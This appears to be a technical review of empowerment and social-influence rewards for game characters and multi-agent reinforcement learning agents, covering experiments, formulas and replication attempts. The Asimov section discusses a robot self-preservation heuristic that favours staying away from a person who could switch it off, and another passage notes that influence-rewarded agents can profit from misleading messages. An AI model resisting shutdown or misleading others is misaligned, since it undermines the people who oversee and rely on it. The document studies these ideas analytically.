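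They then put both characters on a platform surrounded by lava, which takes away one health point per turn. At first the adversary could only move, and it crowded the player. Once it could push, it shoved the player into the lava and blocked every way back. When the researchers also let it heal the player, it still pushed them into the lava, but began healing them when they were close to death, leaving them alive with too little health to get back to the platform. Letting the player die would have reduced the player's empowerment further, but being able to control a living player increased the adversary's own empowerment, and at the default weights this gain outweighed the other. With a smaller weight on its own empowerment, the adversary let the player die.

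The adversary's tactics also changed with its abilities and the platform. An adversary that could fly escaped over the lava from a player who could fight only at close range, then came back and attacked from a distance. When the platform had a tile that restored health, a wounded adversary went to it, pushing the player off the tile if necessary.

The adversary used the same crude model of the player's responses as the companion, but without the correction for trust. It assumed the player was as likely to follow it into the lava as to stay on the platform. Guckelsberger and colleagues propose modelling the player as someone who maximises their own empowerment. They advise against assuming that the player wants to minimise the adversary's empowerment, because people who are trying to reach an exit often avoid a fight.

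### From selected scenes to thousands of games

The evidence for all of this consists of the researchers' descriptions of individual scenes, maps of the empowerment values, and videos. *Intrinsic Motivation in Computational Creativity Applied to Videogames*, Guckelsberger's 2020 doctoral thesis, calls both projects qualitative, observational vignette studies. In the adversary tests, the researchers controlled the player themselves, and they planned to use game-playing programs later to remove any bias this introduced. They also deliberately focused on the combinations of level and ability that changed the adversary's behaviour most. The scenes show that a single rule can produce a bodyguard or a torturer, but not how often it does so in an ordinary level or whether the companion helps someone trying to win.

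*A quantitative study of interactions between coupled empowerment maximising and general game playing agents*, a later master's thesis at Aalto University in Finland with Guckelsberger as adviser, tested this in 39,240 runs on 120 maps with varying rules. The player was a program that chooses moves by simulating many possible continuations. As expected, it scored fewer points against the adversarial NPC than alongside an NPC that acted at random, but supportive behaviour did not emerge.

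This is a serious problem for the original hypothesis, even though the test covered only one game and an artificial player. Part of the reason may be that helping is harder than hindering, because removing most of a player's options interferes with almost any plan, while adding options helps only if the player's plan can use some of them. The player also wins by reaching a particular tile. If the game ends there, the player has no further moves and so no empowerment, which could give a companion that looks far enough ahead a reason to delay the win.

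### Does transfer empowerment do more than keep the character close?

In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) propose a reward for changing what other agents do. They object that NPCs with transfer empowerment simply tend to stay near the player. They add that these NPCs calculate their empowerment from known rules in simple grid worlds, so they cannot learn a model of the other agents or the environment.

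The point about learning is correct for both game studies. The point about staying close fits most of the scenes, and in the corridor it was what the designers wanted. But whether a character stays close depends on what it can do. One of the adversary levels had three turrets aimed at a corridor, which fired when someone stood on triggers far away behind a wall. Transfer empowerment was highest on and around those triggers, and the best trigger changed as the player moved. The adversary stepped on the right ones to hit the player, and waited between two triggers when the player was between two turrets. It left the triggers to attack directly only once the player came near, and when it had only one of its two health points left, it stayed where it was and kept shooting from a distance. Guckelsberger and colleagues call this ability to affect the player operational proximity, which doesn't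 always require being nearby.

A better reason for doubt is that an NPC can easily influence what the player senses. The player's sensors register the relative position of any character in view, so an NPC can raise its transfer empowerment by walking to where the player can see it move. This gives it a lot of control over the player's sensor readings, but the player may have no reason to act on them. When the adversary could only move and looked one step ahead, its transfer empowerment was zero everywhere outside the player's field of view.

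### Three heuristics in place of Asimov's laws

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, applied a similar set of three quantities to robots that work among people. Under Isaac Asimov's laws, from a 1942 story, a robot must not injure a human being or let one come to harm through inaction. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and protect its own existence unless this conflicts with the first two. A robot can't apply these rules as written, because even lawyers argue about what counts as harm, and there is no obvious way to define it in terms of sensor readings. Salge and Polani proposed a measurable quantity for the idea behind each law.

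| Asimov's law | Quantity the robot maximises | Whose actions | Whose sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: do not harm humans or allow harm | Human empowerment | Human's | Human's |
| Second: obey humans | Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | Human's | Robot's |
| Third: protect yourself | Robot empowerment | Robot's | Robot's |

These heuristics are meant to guide how a robot does its main job, or what it does when it has none. They are not meant to be a complete ethics for robots or to reproduce the laws exactly.

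Human empowerment covers both halves of Asimov's First Law, because a robot can lower it by obstructing someone and raise it by removing an obstacle. In one simulation, a laser beam bars a person's way but is harmless to the robot. If the person is close enough for the beam to matter, their empowerment is highest when the robot blocks the beam so they can pass. However, the calculation covers only the person whose actions and sensors the robot models, whereas Asimov's law protects every human being.

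For the Second Law, transfer empowerment runs from the human to the robot, the reverse of the companion's. Salge and Polani argue that a robot can make itself more responsive to a person, but its own actions can affect the person reliably only if the person responds reliably. They also argue that control over a shared variable is limited, so a robot that tries to increase its influence over what a person senses may take control away from that person. In another simulation, the robot copies the person's movements whenever it can see the person, and transfer empowerment is high wherever the person is in view. People could learn to use such reactions to command the robot with simple gestures.

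A robot can respond reliably without obeying. Salge and Polani note that only the consistency of the response counts, not how well it matches the person's action. As with the relay that always reversed a switch, a robot that went left at every signal to go right would get the highest score. The person could learn to signal the other way, but the Second Law requires the robot to follow the order as given.

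Robot empowerment is a heuristic for self-preservation, since a broken robot has no empowerment. It can conflict with human-to-robot transfer empowerment, the heuristic for obedience. Salge and Polani simulated a robot with a safety mechanism that switches it off when a person comes too close. The robot's own empowerment falls near the person, who could disable it by taking a step, so this heuristic favors keeping away. The person's ability to disable the robot also raises human-to-robot transfer empowerment, which favors moving closer.

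The weights settle such conflicts, but Salge and Polani concede that they have no principled way to set them. A strict ranking like Asimov's would not work because almost any action slightly changes human empowerment, so the other two heuristics would rarely affect what the robot does. They also doubt that a strict ranking is desirable, since it would make a robot let every robot on Earth be destroyed to spare one person a scratch. They conjecture that maximising human empowerment over a long enough period would produce the other two behaviours by itself, because people lose options when they lose working, responsive robots.

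Another difficulty they acknowledge is that this conjecture requires a long time horizon. The computation required grows steeply with the horizon, but over short periods the heuristic can favour the wrong choice. For example, environmental laws restrict what people may do now to prevent damage later, and a robot that looked only a few steps ahead would count only the restriction.

The robot also needs to recognise people and have some model of what they can do and perceive. The choice of sensors in this model determines which abilities the robot will protect. If the robot and the human could both sense everything, human empowerment and human-to-robot transfer empowerment would be equal, and the distinction between protecting and obeying would disappear. A robot that learns its model as it goes may at first avoid the people it needs to learn about, because people it doesn't yet understand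 seem as unpredictable to it as people who really are. Salge and Polani suggest that such robots would need something like the socialisation of young animals and children.

Finally, Salge and Polani concede that their formula has the agent fix its actions in advance. It leaves out the control a person has when they can wait to see which way a robot turns and then step past it on the other side. For this reason, they say they have not yet dealt with true multi-agent empowerment.

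## A reward for changing what other agents do

Jaques and colleagues measured influence by how far the action an agent has just taken shifts the probabilities of another agent's actions. This quantity is simpler than a score for whole sequences of actions, and an agent can calculate it after every step. Agents earned this influence reward on top of their points in a game. They learned by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and gradually favours those that bring more reward.

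The influence reward measures an agent's effect on what another agent does, whereas transfer empowerment measures its effect on what the other senses. An agent that walks into another's view gets no influence reward unless this changes the probabilities of the other's actions.

### Comparing an action with its alternatives

Suppose agent k has taken action a and agent j is about to choose an action b. Let z stand for everything else that affects j's choice, such as what j can see. The influence reward for k is

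c(a) = Σ over b of p(b|a,z) log₂ [ p(b|a,z) / p(b|z) ],

where

p(b|z) = Σ over a′ of p(a′|z) p(b|a′,z).

The probability p(b|a,z) describes j's choice given what k actually did. p(b|z) is the average of j's probabilities under each action k could have taken, weighted by how likely k was to take that action. The formula for c(a) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero if j's probabilities after action a match the average, and positive otherwise. If there are several other agents, k is rewarded for the sum of its influence on each of them.

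Jaques and colleagues describe the average as the policy j would follow if it did not consider k. This description is loose, because an agent that could not see k might behave differently from how j behaves in any of the averaged cases.

The agent's total reward is αe + βc, where e is its reward from the game, c is its reward for changing what other agents do, and α and β are the weights on each.

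### From single actions to mutual information

The influence reward scores one action at a time, but its average over k's actions is a mutual information. To see this, multiply each c(a) by the probability p(a|z) that k takes that action, and add up the results. Since p(a|z) p(b|a,z) = p(a,b|z), the total is

Σ over a of p(a|z) c(a) = Σ over a and b of p(a,b|z) log₂ [ p(a,b|z) / ( p(a|z) p(b|z) ) ] = I(A; B | z).

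The middle expression is the mutual information H(B|z) − H(B|A,z) written out in full.

For example, suppose k can move or stay, and j can go up or down. If k moves, j goes up with probability 0.9. If k stays, j goes up with probability 0.1. When k moves half the time, j goes up half the time on average, so moving earns

0.9 log₂ (0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂ (0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.531 bits,

and staying earns the same by symmetry. If k moves only 10% of the time, j goes up 18% of the time on average. This is close to what j does when k stays, so a move now stands out much more.

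| How often k moves | Reward for moving (bits) | Reward for staying (bits) | Average reward (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| 10% | 1.79 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| 1% | 2.44 | less than 0.01 | 0.02 |

An agent can earn a large reward for a rare action, but not often. Moving earns k more than staying, so k learns to move more, which lowers the reward for each move until both actions earn the same. In this example, the rewards become equal when k moves 50% of the time, which also maximizes the mutual information. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm for finding channel capacity works in a similar way. The average influence reward is therefore an effective empowerment over j's action, measured under k's current policy. Training pushes it towards the capacity as long as j's responses stay the same and the game doesn't reward something else. Jaques and colleagues caution that whether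 agents reach high mutual information depends on how learning unfolds. They reward the specific action, not the average, so that k can more easily learn which of its actions had an effect.

Jaques and colleagues also tried other ways to compare the probabilities, including pointwise mutual information, which uses only the action j took. In the example at 50%, k would earn log₂ (0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.85 bits if it moved and j went up, and lose about 2.32 bits if j went down. The average is again 0.531. They found that the choice of measure made little difference.

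None of these measures depends on whether the influence is welcome. If j instead went down when k moved and up when k stayed, k would earn the same reward. Shah and colleagues note that an agent earns the reward whether or not the effect benefits the agent or its targets.

### What the calculation holds fixed

For the two drivers at a red light, the influence reward distinguishes influence from a common cause only if z includes the light. In that case, the influence is zero if the second driver would brake at the light whatever the first did.

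In the basic version, z has to contain both j's current view and j's memory. Jaques and colleagues' agents use an LSTM, a type of neural network that carries information from one step to the next, so an earlier event may still affect several agents at once. The researchers built the networks and can store every input, so they can rerun j's network with only k's action changed.

Jaques and colleagues call this calculation counterfactual because it starts from one particular situation. It is easier than the counterfactual question about the unreliable relay because it compares j's probabilities before j draws an action, so it doesn't require working out how that draw would have gone.

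The basic version measures influence within a single step, so k must act first and j must see k's action before choosing its own. If k's choice also depended on j's in the same step, neither agent could go first. Jaques and colleagues therefore divide the agents into influencers, which receive the reward and act first, and the rest, which respond.

This restriction goes away if the reward measures how k's action now affects j's action at the next step, because all agents can then act at once and each can influence every other. The calculation becomes harder, though, because k may have eaten an apple or blocked a path by the next step, and j will react to that as well. Predicting j's response therefore requires predicting how the surroundings change.

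### A learned model of the other agents

The system that calculates the reward needs access to the inside of every agent to read j's probabilities directly from j's network. Agents that train separately don't have this access. Jaques and colleagues therefore gave each agent its own model of other agents, an extra branch of the agent's network with its own memory. It takes in what the agent sees and what everyone has just done, and predicts what each of the others will do next. During training, the agent adjusts the model by comparing these predictions with what the others then did. The agent estimates its own influence by comparing the model's predictions for the action it took with those for the alternatives.

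This version of the reward only counts an agent's influence on agents it can see, because its predictions about unseen agents are less accurate. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that this could encourage agents to stay close together, a behaviour they had criticised in game characters with transfer empowerment. They consider it reasonable for a social reward, since people also like to spend time near others.

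Prediction errors still affect the reward when it is limited to visible agents. The divergence is never negative, so errors in different directions don't cancel out. If k has no influence but its model wrongly predicts that j will react differently to each of k's actions, k earns a reward for the mistake. The reward also depends on predictions of how j would react to actions k didn't take, while training tests the model only on actions k took. If k always moves in a certain situation, nothing in its experience corrects a wrong prediction of what j would do if k stayed.

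### Two games with a conflict of interest

Jaques and colleagues tested the reward in two games, each with five agents on a grid who score 1 point for every apple they collect. In Cleanup, apples grow only if agents clean a polluted river, and an agent can't pick apples while it is cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, and a patch that agents have stripped bare does not recover. Agents see only the area around them. They can fire a beam, but the shooter loses 1 point and any agent it hits loses 50.

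In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) classify Cleanup as a public goods dilemma, in which some agent has to give up some of its own reward to provide a resource that everyone shares, and Harvest as a commons dilemma, in which each agent is tempted to use up a resource for its own benefit. They penalised agents whose rewards differed too much from those of the group, which produced the best earlier scores, 275 in Cleanup and 750 in Harvest. Their method requires agents to see each other's rewards, whereas influence agents need to see only each other's actions.

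Jaques and colleagues ran three experiments in both games. They trained the agents with A3C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They compared influence agents with plain A3C agents and with agents that had the same extra abilities but no influence reward. For each type of agent, they searched at random for good training settings, then reported the results of the best setting over five runs with different random seeds.

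They expected the reward to help for two reasons. Agents whose actions carry information about each other should coordinate better. Learning also gets noisier as more agents join, because each agent's results depend on what all the others do. Linking the agents' actions should reduce this noise.

### An agent that signals where the apples are

In the first experiment, agents could take into account what the others were doing, even outside their own view. This alone raised the total score, and adding the influence reward eventually raised it significantly further in both games.

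The researchers then examined how the high-scoring agents behaved. In one Cleanup run, the only agent with the influence reward walked across the map when it was going after an apple and otherwise stood still. The other agents kept wandering while they waited for apples. When the influencer set off towards an apple that a nearby agent couldn't see, that agent could infer the apple's direction from the movement. When the influencer stood still, an agent cleaning the river could tell that no apples had appeared yet. Jaques and colleagues describe this as a binary code and compare it to the waggle dance of bees. They saw something similar in Harvest.

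The signal worked because the influencer stopped moving for any other reason. If it had wandered like the others, they would have learned little from its movement and had no reason to respond. The influencer helped the group by sharing information, but it seems to have left the others to do the cleaning that makes apples grow, since it stood within sight of the apples.

The researchers picked this example from their best runs, so it doesn't show how often such signals develop. In the best Cleanup setting, the agents that responded to the influencer also earned a reward for being influenced, which gave them a reason to attend to the influencer even when doing so brought no apples. The best Harvest setting, with three influencers, did not include this extra reward.

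A smaller test isolated the effect of the reward. One agent was stuck in a box, and another could either open the box or eat from an unlimited supply of apples. Plain A3C agents never opened the box once they had settled on a strategy. Agents with the influence reward opened it in 88% of runs, usually within the first few steps. The reward spiked at that moment because the trapped agent's behaviour suddenly changed. Jaques and colleagues call opening the box prosocial, and in this case it was, but shutting a free agent in a box would change its behaviour too. The agents didn't have that option, so the test couldn't show whether they would have taken it.

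### Messages and the final scores

In the second experiment, each agent also sent a symbol at every step, which all the other agents received at the next step. The best settings used nine symbols in Cleanup and seven in Harvest. The influence reward applied only to the choice of symbol, and agents learned their other actions from the game reward alone. For most of the training, these agents scored significantly more than agents that learned both their messages and their other actions from the game reward alone. In Cleanup, the best setting had α = 0, so agents learned what to send purely from how much it influenced others.

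The third experiment used the model of other agents, with a one-step delay and no access to anyone else's network. Learning to predict the others helped somewhat even without the influence reward, probably because it trained the agents' networks to pick out useful features of the scene, but adding the reward helped more.

| Agents | Final total score in Cleanup | Final total score in Harvest |
|---|---|---|
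| Plain A3C | 89 | 485 |
| Hughes and colleagues' inequity-averse agents | 275 | 750 |
| Basic influence | 190 | 1073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence with a model of other agents | 392 | 588 |

All six influence scores were higher than those of plain A3C agents, but only three beat the earlier record, and no version beat it in both games. The version with a learned model, the only one suited to agents that train separately, set the record in Cleanup but fell well short of the record in Harvest.

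Influence agents had more settings to tune than plain agents, and the best of many combinations of settings tends to look better than a typical one. Jaques and colleagues partly addressed this by also comparing the five best combinations for each type of agent, and influence agents still did better.

A high total reward doesn't always mean that agents cooperated. In some Harvest runs, one agent never learned to collect apples, and the total was very high because one fewer agent was stripping the patches. Jaques and colleagues left out these runs, as Hughes and colleagues had done. *Gossip Agents* (2026) describes a related effect in a version of Harvest whose beam temporarily removes an agent from the game. Agents learn to remove their rivals, and the apples last because fewer agents are picking them, even though no agent shows restraint. In Jaques and colleagues' version, the beam imposes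 a fine instead of removing anyone. They also multiplied each total by a measure of how evenly the agents shared it, and influence agents still scored higher.

A comparison with agents that shared in each other's rewards shows why equality matters. These agents reached high total rewards, but in Cleanup, every solution that scored more than 20 left at least one agent with no reward.

### Whether an influential message has to be useful

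Jaques and colleagues concede that an agent could influence another's actions harmfully. An agent that aims its beam at others to drive them off, for instance, would strongly influence where they go. But they argue that influential messages must contain useful information. A listener is free to ignore messages and learns its actions only from the game reward, so if it changes its behaviour in response to them, doing so must have increased its reward.

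This reasoning holds only for repeated play, as they acknowledge. A speaker that sends false messages will lose its influence once the listener learns to ignore it, but in a single encounter the listener has no chance to learn. A listener partway through training may also respond to a message only because its network has not yet learned to ignore that input.

Even an experienced listener can follow messages that mislead it. Suppose an apple is equally likely to be on the left or the right, the listener can't see it, and the speaker's messages are correct 60% of the time. The listener does best by following all of them, because guessing would be right only half the time. The speaker then earns as much influence reward for the 40% of messages that are wrong as for the others. The argument therefore shows only that messages help on average, compared with ignoring them.

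Jaques and colleagues also found that agents that were more influenced by messages scored more themselves. Across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds, the correlation was 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. This fits their argument, but it could have another explanation. Some settings produce better learners, and a better learner may both collect more apples and make more use of everything it observes, including messages.

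They also found that an agent's influence exceeded its own average in fewer than 10% of steps. They interpret this as agents listening selectively and responding only when a message is relevant. Another possible explanation is that agents in the game are rarely undecided enough for a message to change their choice.

### Signalling without listening

In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguished two parts of communication. Positive signalling means that an agent's messages are related to what it observes or does. Positive listening means that the messages affect how the recipient behaves. They trained agents that showed positive signalling but almost no positive listening.

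The agents played short games in which each agent's payoff depended on both agents' choices. The payoffs changed at random every round, and both agents saw them and exchanged messages before choosing. With two actions and four possible messages, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action was 0.202, so the agents seemed to be announcing their plans. Lowe and colleagues then trained new agents and replaced every message with a random one before it reached the other agent. The mutual information was almost the same, at 0.198, even though no information could get through.

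The correlation came from the network's design. An agent used the same layers to choose its action and its message. These layers learned to separate situations by the action they called for, so the messages also differed by action. When Lowe and colleagues used separate networks for actions and messages, the figure fell to 0.028.

They also measured listening directly, by altering a message and checking how the recipient's action probabilities changed. In 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest, the result was within 2% of the value that indicates no influence. The agents had little reason to listen, since they could already roughly predict each other's actions from the payoffs.

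In their message experiment, Jaques and colleagues found that agents with the influence reward matched symbols to their own actions more consistently than agents without it, and concluded that the communication was more meaningful. In Lowe and colleagues' terms, this is evidence of signalling only, and it doesn't show that any agent was listening. The networks in both groups shared layers between actions and messages, so this design doesn't by itself explain the difference between the groups.

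Jaques and colleagues also measured the mutual information between one agent's symbol and another's next action, which was close to zero for agents without the influence reward. Lowe and colleagues explain why such a result can be misleading. Suppose a speaker always announces its choice truthfully, and the listener's best reply is to match it under some payoffs and do the opposite under others. A listener that replies perfectly relies on every message, but if the two cases are equally common, the mutual information across them is zero. For influence agents, the measure was high only in steps where influence was at least average, which is unsurprising because messages changed behaviour most in those steps. Each reported value was also the highest among all pairs of agents.

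Lowe and colleagues recommend measuring causal influence instead, which is essentially the quantity that Jaques and colleagues used as a reward. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey of the field, endorses this and treats high causal influence as enough to establish communication. That goes too far, because Lowe and colleagues list causal influence as sufficient for listening but not for signalling. A speaker might pick symbols without regard to anything it sees, and the listener might still obey them. If agents were trained to maximise causal influence, a high value is also evidence of little more than successful training. The best evidence that their messages were useful is the group's higher score.

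### Paying a speaker that nobody listens to

Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested the influence reward on tasks that agents can't do well without communicating. Angeliki Lazaridou co-wrote this paper and the original. In the first task, a speaker and a listener each see a different handwritten digit. The speaker sends one of 20 messages, and both agents earn a point if the listener gives the sum of the two digits.

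Communication developed in none of the 50 runs without an extra incentive, and in none of the 50 runs that rewarded the speaker for influence. It developed in 88% of runs when the researchers encouraged the listener to respond differently to different messages, in 98% when they encouraged the speaker to send different messages for different digits, and in all 50 runs when they did both.

The influence reward's formula helps explain the failure. If the listener ignores messages, no message changes its probabilities, so the speaker always earns zero and has nothing to learn from. Eccles and colleagues report that the speaker did seem unable to gain any influence. They also point out that the most influential message for a given listener need not be related to the digit the speaker sees. Suppose a listener tends to answer "nine" but answers "four" after one rare symbol. The speaker can earn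 influence by sending that symbol at suitable intervals, whatever digit it sees. The listener would eventually learn to ignore the symbol, but the reward itself gives the speaker no reason to start describing its digit.

The second task was a treasure hunt in a set of tunnels. One agent could find the treasure but not reach it, and the other could reach it but had to search at length unless its partner told it where to look. Useful communication developed without any help in 28% of runs, so the speaker should have had some influence to build on, but rewarding it for influence did not significantly improve the score. Encouraging both signalling and listening raised the share of successful runs to 94%.

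These results conflict with the claim that the influence reward alone is generally enough to teach agents to communicate. They don't directly contradict the scores in Cleanup and Harvest, where agents could already learn a lot from watching each other and the researchers searched widely for good settings. Eccles and colleagues also studied only tasks in which both agents share a reward, so a speaker had nothing to gain from misleading its listener.

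### Attempts to reproduce the results

Xiang, Cross and colleagues (2023), in *From Centralized to Self-Supervised*, built their own version of the influence reward using a learned model of other agents, and tested it in both games. All five agents earned the reward for influencing others they could see. In Cleanup, they scored slightly more than agents without it, and about the same as agents rewarded for curiosity, that is, for encountering things they failed to predict. Agents that took each other's rewards into account did much better. In Harvest, the influence reward made no substantial difference.

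This independent test included a proper search for good settings, but it did not repeat the original experiments exactly. Xiang and colleagues used PPO, a different reinforcement learning algorithm, and limited resources kept their training to at most a million steps. In their first experiment, Jaques and colleagues gradually increased the weight of the influence reward over at least 20 million steps. The later study therefore shows that the reward adds little early in training, when agents in the original experiments might not have shown much benefit either. Its finding about curiosity is harder to dismiss, because if an unrelated reward helps just as much, part of the benefit may come from giving agents something to learn from while apples are scarce, rather than from influence.

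*Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, a master's thesis at Utrecht University, combined curiosity with a social form of empowerment in the same two games and found no conclusive evidence that either changed the results. It used PPO, which failed altogether in Harvest, and did not tune the training settings.

A discussion on the website hosting the games' public code, *train_baseline might not working in cleanup environment*, suggests that scores are sensitive to tuning. In it, joonleesky (2019) reported that plain agents in Cleanup scored zero even after 20 million steps. A commenter who refers to the influence paper as their own replied that zero is normal for A3C agents in this game, and that the paper's higher baseline came from an unusually extensive search for good settings. This makes the original comparison fairer, since the plain agents were carefully tuned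 too, but anyone with fewer resources should expect much lower scores. When joonleesky later tried to reproduce Hughes and colleagues' inequity-averse agents, only one run in five reached a high score.

The code includes the model of other agents, so anyone can train agents with it. But the documentation in timf34's copy of the project, *Sequential Social Dilemma Games*, shows results only for PPO without tuning and describes A3C as untested. Neither Xiang and colleagues nor the Utrecht thesis combined A3C with the long training and extensive search behind the original scores. Their results show that adding the influence reward to a different algorithm, with modest resources, brings little or no gain in these games, but they don't show that the original scores were wrong.

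## Later influence rewards and the search for useful influence

An agent can strongly influence its teammates without helping them, and Jaques and colleagues' reward treats helpful, harmful and pointless influence alike. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, give an example with predators that hunt as a team. One predator moves aside, which changes little at first but a few steps later lets a teammate reach a better position for the capture. Another disrupts a teammate's route and spoils the capture, but a reward for immediate influence favours this disruption over moving aside.

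Later methods differ in whether they reward influence on another agent's action, state or expected score, in how many steps ahead they look, and in how they filter out influence that isn't worth rewarding. Nearly all the tests use teams with one shared score, so the conflicts of interest in Cleanup and Harvest don't arise, and "useful" means useful to the team.

### Influence on states and expected scores

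In *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) wanted agents to find rewards they can reach only together. In a task called Pass, two agents start in one room and score only when both have reached the next. The door between the rooms opens only while an agent stands on a switch. An agent can't stand on a switch and walk through the door at the same time, so the first one through has to hold it open from the far side for the other.

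The first of their two methods rewards influence on another agent's next state. If agents 1 and 2 are in states s₁ and s₂ and take actions a₁ and a₂, agent 1's influence on agent 2's next state s₂′ is

log₂ [ p(s₂′ | s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂) / p(s₂′ | s₂, a₂) ].

The probability in the denominator uses only agent 2's own state and action, while the one in the numerator also uses agent 1's. The average of the log ratio is a mutual information. Suppose agent 1 is on the switch in a tenth of the cases in which agent 2 tries to walk through the door. Each time agent 2 gets through, agent 1's influence is log₂ (1/0.1) ≈ 3.32 bits. The influence would be just as large if there were nothing useful behind the door.

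The second method measures influence on agent 2's expected return, the total reward agent 2 can expect from then on. In effect, it multiplies the change in each state's probability by that state's value. Standing on the switch raises agent 2's chance of getting through the door from 0.1 to 1. If the next room is worth 10 points more than staying put, this influence is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 points. If the door leads to a cupboard that is worth no more than staying put, the influence is worth nothing.

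This filter depends on knowing which states are valuable, and agents don't know that before anyone has scored. The method therefore needs another signal early in training, and its expected return also includes intrinsic rewards, as *PIMAEX* (2025) notes in its summary. *PIMAEX* proposes a related reward for influencing how other agents explore.

### Rewarding the agent that responds

Agents that train together can come to rely on each other's habits. An agent may do what works when its partner acts as usual, without checking what the partner is actually doing. To counter this, van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, rewarded agents for being responsive. Their measure of agent k's potential influence on agent j is

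E(s) = max over ω of I(k's action now; j's next action | s),

where ω stands for hypothetical probabilities of k's actions. This is transfer empowerment, except that it measures the effect on what j does instead of what j senses.

Because of the maximum, social empowerment doesn't depend on how k actually behaves. In the earlier example, where k moves or stays, the average influence reward falls almost to zero when k rarely moves, but social empowerment stays at 0.531 bits. Agents can therefore settle on one good course of action without losing the reward, as long as they would still react if their partner did something else.

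Methods also differ in which agent they reward. In the communication task, van der Heiden and colleagues used the reward to train the listener, which can increase its reward by reacting more reliably. Eccles and colleagues had found that encouraging the listener worked where rewarding the speaker for influence failed.

In this task, a speaker that can't move sends symbols to guide a listener to a target landmark. With three landmarks and three symbols, social empowerment made no real difference. The listener reached the target in 91.1% of episodes with it, 92.0% with plain MADDPG (a standard algorithm for training several agents together) and 88.0% with the influence reward. A harder version had six landmarks, only five symbols, and six obstacles that only the speaker could see. The listener then reached the target in 61.1% of episodes with social empowerment, 40.5% with plain MADDPG and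 31.5% with the influence reward. It also hit fewer obstacles with social empowerment.

van der Heiden and colleagues give these figures without any measure of how much they varied between training runs. They also did not pair their agents with unfamiliar partners, so the results show better learning rather than robustness to a change of partner. They acknowledge that their measure takes no account of whether a reaction is good, and rely on the task reward to select useful ones.

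A second version of the reward measures the capacity from the agents' joint actions to the next state of the world. In a test where three agents had to spread out over three landmarks, collisions fell to 13.3%, from 53.3% with plain MADDPG and 43.3% with the version that rewards responsiveness. The joint measure has no separate term for one agent's influence on another. It probably helped because crowded agents have little room to manoeuvre, so part of the benefit of social empowerment may come from avoiding crowding.

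### Replaying a moment with a different action

MAGIC, which Yu and colleagues published in May 2026, measures influence several steps ahead and uses the team's success to filter which influence it rewards. It calculates this reward only during training, when the full state of the game is available. After training, each agent acts on its own observations.

The calculation starts from a recorded state and the action each agent took in it. To score one agent, the program creates a factual branch, which keeps the agent's recorded action, and 64 counterfactual branches. Each counterfactual branch replaces that action with a randomly chosen alternative and leaves the teammates' recorded actions unchanged.

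A neural network then predicts how each branch continues. It was trained on real play to predict the next state from the current state and everyone's actions. After the first step, the program feeds the predicted state to the agents' current policies, which pick the next actions, and so on for three steps in the main experiments. Because teammates' responses come from their actual policies, the network has to predict only how the game state changes.

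Finally, the program compares where the teammates end up. If zⱼ(h) describes teammate j after h steps of the factual branch (its position and health, for example) and zⱼᵏ(h) describes it in counterfactual branch k, the agent's influence score is

c = average over steps h, teammates j and branches k of ‖zⱼ(h) − zⱼᵏ(h)‖.

This is a distance rather than a number of bits, and it is large if most of the alternatives would have left the teammates in a different situation. MAGIC treats all alternatives as equally likely, so it doesn't give rare actions the bonus that the influence reward gives them.

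When teammates' policies are random, the two branches can diverge because teammates drew different actions, even if the replaced action had no effect. The error analysis by Yu and colleagues assumes that the branches share their random draws, but their description of training does not mention this.

The filter, or gate, depends on

A = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where r is the team's reward for the step, V is a learned estimate of the team's future reward from a state, and γ slightly discounts the future. A is positive if the step went better than expected. The program rescales A by its recent average and spread to get a value u, and the agent earns

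0.05 × c / (1 + e^(−u)),

with c rescaled and capped at 5. The gate reduces the reward for influence in bad steps but doesn't remove it. An average step keeps 50% of the reward, a step one standard deviation above average keeps 73%, and a step two standard deviations below average still keeps 12%. All agents share the same gate, so an agent that got in the way can still earn a good reward if its teammates made up for it.

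Yu and colleagues compared MAGIC with the influence reward and two of its successors. PMIC encourages mutual information between agents in episodes that scored well and discourages it in those that scored badly. SCIC rewards causal influence over a single step. The table gives averages over five training runs, and its StarCraft column covers six battle scenarios.

| Method | Predator–prey score | StarCraft win rate (%) |
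|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithm alone | 34.1 | 73.3 |
| Influence reward | 42.9 | not tested |
| PMIC | 44.6 | 69.4 |
| SCIC | 45.4 | 78.1 |
| MAGIC | 57.6 | 86.0 |

MAGIC also came first in two other simple movement tasks. Its largest relative gain over SCIC was 36.4%, but the score only changed from −1.1 to −0.7. In StarCraft, PMIC did worse than the standard algorithm alone, so adding a filter tied to success doesn't guarantee an improvement.

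### Concentrating on what rarely changes

Teammates can also waste their influence by dividing it among too many things. In a task called Push-2-Box, two agents must get either of two boxes to a wall before time runs out. A box moves one cell when one agent pushes it and two cells when both do, and only joint pushing is fast enough. The agents get no reward until a box reaches the wall.

Park, Lee and Han (2025), in *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reward agents for changing parts of the state, such as a box's position, instead of changing what other agents do. Their influence on part d is

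Inf(d) = Σ over agents of ( predicted change in d − average predicted change if that agent acted at random ),

where the size of the change counts but not its direction. This needs no response model, because the calculation looks one step ahead and leaves the other agents' actions as they were.

On its own, this measure doesn't favour teamwork. Suppose one of an agent's eight possible moves pushes the box beside it. If both agents push the same box, it moves two cells, and replacing either agent's action with a random one reduces the average distance to 1.125 cells. Each agent therefore contributes 0.875, for a total of 1.75. If they push different boxes, each still contributes 0.875, so the total is the same.

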